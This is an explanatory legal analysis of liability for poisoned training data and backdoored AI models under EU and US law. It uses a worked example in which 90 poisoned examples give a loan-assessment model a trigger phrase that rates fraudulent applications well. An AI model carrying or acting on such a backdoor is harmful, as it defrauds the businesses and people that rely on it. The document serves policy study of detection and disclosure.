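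Whether poisoned data or a backdoored model counts as a vulnerability is less clear. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A backdoor in a finished product fits this definition well, since anyone who knows the trigger can use it. The Act's preamble also gives data poisoning as an example of an AI-specific vulnerability. However, that passage concerns high-risk systems, and the preamble is not binding.

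The borrowed material itself fits the Act's definition of a component less well. A component must be software or hardware, and the Act defines software as the part of a system that consists of computer code. The insurer's 50,000 conversations are neither software nor hardware. An adapter is a file of numbers that code reads, so lawyers could disagree about whether it counts as software. On a narrow reading, a manufacturer that found poison in a dataset would have to repair its own product but would not have to tell the dataset's publisher. Illegal images or accidental errors in a dataset would usually fall outside the Act, because they give an attacker nothing to exploit.

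The Act gives companies some reason not to look for vulnerabilities, because it bars manufacturers from selling products with *known* exploitable ones. It offsets this by requiring care with components and regular security tests, but these duties start only in December 2027. Until then, the Act requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities they know about, but not to search for any.

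### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for governments to put it into national law. Software, including software used over the internet, is a product under the directive, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. A security weakness can make a product defective, and the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the criminal who exploited it.

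The directive doesn't require anyone to test or to warn others, but a manufacturer that never checked for defects has little protection under it. To use the relevant defence, the manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. If a published scanner would have found the backdoor, the defence fails even if the manufacturer had never heard of the scanner. If it was a cryptographic backdoor that no efficient test can find, the defence would probably succeed, except in a country that has removed it for that type of product. Most real cases would fall between these two. For example, a court would have to decide whether a defect is discoverable when the best scanner finds 88% of backdoors of one kind.

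Once an injured person's claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence and to compile new documents from information it already has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption. A company with no test records can therefore still lose, though a damaging test report would make the claim easier to prove.

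The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, and neither can use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. Contracts can still settle which company ultimately pays. For example, a small software company's customer can agree not to recover the compensation from it. Product Law Perspective (2026), a law-firm publication, advises companies to revisit their supplier contracts and check their insurance.

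Several exclusions limit the directive's effect on contamination:

- **Free software.** The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people supply outside a business. If a company builds such software into a product, the company is liable for the defects and the volunteer isn't.
- **Information.** "Information" is not a product, which probably excludes a set of conversations. A claimant could reply that the directive defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that is integrated into a product.
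- **Companies' losses.** Only people can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the destruction of non-work data. Purely financial losses and leaks of private information don't count, though other laws may cover them.

The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal from 2022, would have helped companies as well as individuals. In negligence lawsuits, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. A company that suffers a loss must therefore rely on its contracts and national law.

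### Rules on child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC when they actually know about it, but expressly doesn't require them to search for it. It also lets providers choose what details of the material to include, which helps explain how Amazon could send reports without the file or its hash. A company that trains models but doesn't carry or store other people's communications may not count as a provider.

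A provider that never scans its training data therefore has nothing to report under this section and doesn't break it. If it scans and finds illegal images, it must report them and also deal with the fact that it possesses them. Federal law has no general exception for developers who handle such images to test data. Someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them has a defence, but NudeNet contained more than 120 pictures of known victims.

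Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill in July 2025 to make screening less risky. It would encourage developers to find, remove and report known CSAM, according to Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). Under the U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), NIST would write a voluntary framework for doing this. The bill would protect developers and data collectors from lawsuits for detecting, removing or reporting the material in accordance with the framework, unless they acted maliciously, recklessly or with gross negligence. The last action listed by the bill tracker Legilist, in *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, was the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

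Even if the bill passed, its protection would be narrow. It covers only datasets collected with automated web tools, so it would include LAION-5B but not a set of conversations written by hand. Independent researchers such as Thiel's team might not count as developers or data collectors. The bill bars a "cause of action", which normally means a civil lawsuit, so it doesn't clearly protect anyone from prosecution for possessing the images. It also leaves section 2258A unchanged, so developers still wouldn't have to search.

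CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) reports that criminal liability had prevented developers in Britain from checking whether their models could produce child sexual abuse images. An amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill was intended to let "authorised testers", including technology companies and child-protection charities, run these checks. The checks would test what a model produces, which is different from searching its training data.

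The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) says it takes effect on 29 June, but at least one section came into force the day it became law, so the June date doesn't show whether the testing scheme is running. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to create CSAM.

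Under the EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act, companies may not sell a system that foreseeably generates CSAM unless it has reasonable safeguards. This rule applies from 2 December 2026. The preamble lists data cleaning as one possible safeguard, alongside refusal training and output filters, so a developer could comply without searching its training data. The changes also allow testers to check whether a system generates CSAM where national law gives them a defence. Not knowing what the system can do is a weak excuse, because the rule covers what was reasonably foreseeable.

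### Negligence and wilful blindness in US law

The United States has no general federal law that requires developers to test borrowed data or models for contamination. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a bill that would fine advanced AI developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal evaluations, but it is not law. For now, most cases would depend on contracts and negligence law, which requires reasonable care.

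In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. In the earlier example of a $20,000 test, one user who stood to save $4,000 would not be careless to skip it, but a model maker with 50 such customers would be. Courts rarely do the calculation so literally, and the maker would be liable only if it owed those customers a duty of care.

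A model maker could not defend a failure to test by pointing out that few others test. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs had no radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Under some laws, a company is liable only if it knew certain facts, but it can't always avoid liability by refusing to find out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believed there was a high probability that a fact was true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

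Global-Tech was a patent case, and its application to AI training data is untested. Under the court's definition, an insurer that had never thought about backdoors would not be wilfully blind. An insurer might be if its engineer reported strange replies to a particular phrase and its managers ordered the engineer to stop investigating. The rule therefore discourages companies from ignoring a specific warning but gives them no reason to run a first test.

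### Disclaimers and disclosure

Open models and datasets usually come "as is". The Apache 2.0 licence, which many models on Hugging Face use, disclaims all warranties and most liability, and makes users responsible for deciding whether the material is suitable. In US sales law, "as is" normally removes the unstated promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. Courts don't always treat software as goods, and a free download may not be a sale. In either case, the user has even less to rely on.

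An explicit promise is harder to disclaim. If a supplier sells a dataset with the statement "screened for known CSAM" and the statement is false, the buyer may be able to sue. A cautious supplier may therefore run the scan without mentioning it, or not run it at all. A supplier that knows about contamination and lies about it can also be liable for fraud. Someone who gives material away faces less legal risk if they don't know it is contaminated.

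As a paying customer, the insurer could require its suppliers to run named scans, keep a snapshot of the data, and report any contamination within a fixed time of discovering it. It can't negotiate such terms with a stranger who uploads a dataset or model to a hub.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in the state must publish a general description of its training data, including the sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and how it was cleaned. The law covers fine-tuning, so the insurer would have to describe its 50,000 conversations if Californians could use the assistant. These descriptions could help an investigator find products built on the same dataset. But the law doesn't require developers to give a hash or version number, test for contamination, or warn anyone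 when a problem is found.

### One poisoned dataset under EU law

Suppose a volunteer publishes 50,000 examples of loan applications and assessments on a hub, under a free licence. An attacker contributed 90 of them. A company fine-tunes a model on the set and sells it to a bank as a program for assessing loan applications. The program gives a good rating to any application that contains a certain phrase, and the bank loses $4 million to fraudsters. In this example, the program went on sale after the postponed rules took effect.

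| Whom the bank could sue | What it would have to prove in the EU | What it would have to prove in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who the attacker is, and a deliberate wrong under national law | Who the attacker is, and intentional, unauthorised damage under federal computer-crime law |
| Volunteer | Carelessness, in a country that allows such claims for financial loss | Carelessness, and that a volunteer owes a duty of care to an unknown bank |
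| Hub | That it knew the material was illegal and failed to act promptly, and that national law makes it liable | A claim that gets around the federal law protecting websites from liability for other people's content |
| Model maker | That the program broke the contract and caused the loss | The same, or that the maker committed fraud |

The contract with the model maker is the bank's best chance of compensation in the EU. The bank doesn't have to find the poisoned dataset to show that the program failed. The bank can't claim under the product liability directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. It also can't use the directive's rules on disclosure and presumed defects.

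Business contracts often limit damages. If this one limits them to the annual fee of $200,000, the bank will recover 5% of its loss unless it can get the limit set aside. Under that limit, a detailed $300,000 investigation would cost more than the bank recovered in the lawsuit.

Other rules give the bank and the model maker reasons to investigate. DORA, an EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires the bank to identify and document the root causes of computer incidents. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the model maker, once it knows about the fraud, to warn the authorities and affected users, which should alert other banks that have the same program. But Article 20 of the AI Act might not require the maker to investigate the causes, because the backdoor cost the bank money without endangering anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

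The investigation could easily stop at the model maker. The maker has no supplier agreement with the volunteer and little hope of compensation from them, and the duty to tell a component's maintainer may not cover a dataset. The maker must identify the bad examples to retrain the program without them, but it could do so without telling anyone. Everyone else who trained on the same 50,000 examples would then remain exposed, even though they would benefit most from tracing the poison to its source.

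### The same dataset under US law

An American bank would probably have a contract with a similar limit. It couldn't easily avoid the limit by suing for negligence, because most states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between companies that could have dealt with the risk in a contract. Strict liability for defective products has a similar restriction.

The bank does have better access to evidence. Each side in a US civil case can normally demand relevant documents from the other, including test records. If the documents show that the model maker knew about the backdoor and concealed it, the bank can sue for fraud, and a court may refuse to enforce the limit on damages. Suppose the bank will get $200,000 anyway, and searching for proof of fraud would cost another $300,000. With a 10% chance of recovering the remaining $3.8 million, the search is worth $380,000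 on average, so the bank should go ahead. With a 2% chance, it would be worth only $76,000.

This gives the model maker a reason not to write down what it finds. After hackers stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons even without a lawsuit. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators about such cases for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* and found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a final report or put recommendations in writing, so that the findings can't be used in court.

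Although that research concerns data breaches rather than contaminated models, it provides direct evidence, which the economic models lacked, that liability affects how companies investigate. Destroying evidence is riskier than not creating it, because US courts can punish a company that deletes electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. A model maker that quietly erased the poisoned examples after the bank complained could therefore make its position worse.

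The volunteer is a poor target for a lawsuit. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A text dataset is more like that book than like a machine. But the court mentioned that software might count as a product, and the plaintiffs had sued the publisher, not the authors, whose role is closer to the volunteer's.

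Tracing the poison to the volunteer could still be worthwhile for the bank if it led to the attacker. The volunteer or the hub may have records of who contributed the 90 examples. If the bank learned the attacker's name, it could sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims for some kinds of deliberate damage to computers but excludes claims for negligent software design. The attacker would also need to have money the bank could recover.

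### Safe harbours for testers

A safe harbour protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. Some already exist for companies that host other people's material. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host doesn't lose its protection from liability just because it voluntarily searches for illegal content. In the US, online providers that report CSAM under section 2258A have some protection from lawsuits over their reports.

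The argument for protecting people who test for CSAM is that handling the material can be a crime. Stanford could search LAION-5B without holding the pictures only because Microsoft and child-safety organisations helped. A small developer without such partners may reasonably decide not to look. The main argument against protection is that offenders could pose as testers. Britain's plan to authorise testers in advance reduces this danger, but a similar scheme for datasets would not have covered Russo, who didn't know that his dataset needed testing. A safe harbour from lawsuits or prosecution also wouldn't have stopped Google from suspending his account under its own rules.

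Developers looking for poisoned text or backdoors can generally test a model they have downloaded without breaking the law. They have more reason to worry that the results could be used against them in court. A safe harbour could keep test reports out of court, or reduce the damages a company pays if it tested and reported what it found. The interviews on data breaches support this idea, because they suggest that companies would keep better records if they had this kind of protection.

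But keeping reports out of court would deprive victims of what may be their only proof that a company knew about a backdoor and sold the product anyway. Companies could also run a cheap test that finds little to qualify for protection, and regulators would struggle to specify a better one. If companies skip tests mainly because of the cost, or because they assume somebody else has done them, legal protection will change little.

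A narrower safe harbour would reduce damages only for companies that promptly told the supplier, the hub and their own customers what they had found. Arlen and Kraakman similarly propose reducing fines for companies that monitor and report. In the bank example, the safe harbour would give the model maker a reason to contact the volunteer, which current law doesn't clearly do. The protection would need to depend on the report's quality as well as its speed. Otherwise companies could qualify by sending large numbers of unchecked alerts, like those Amazon sent to NCMEC.
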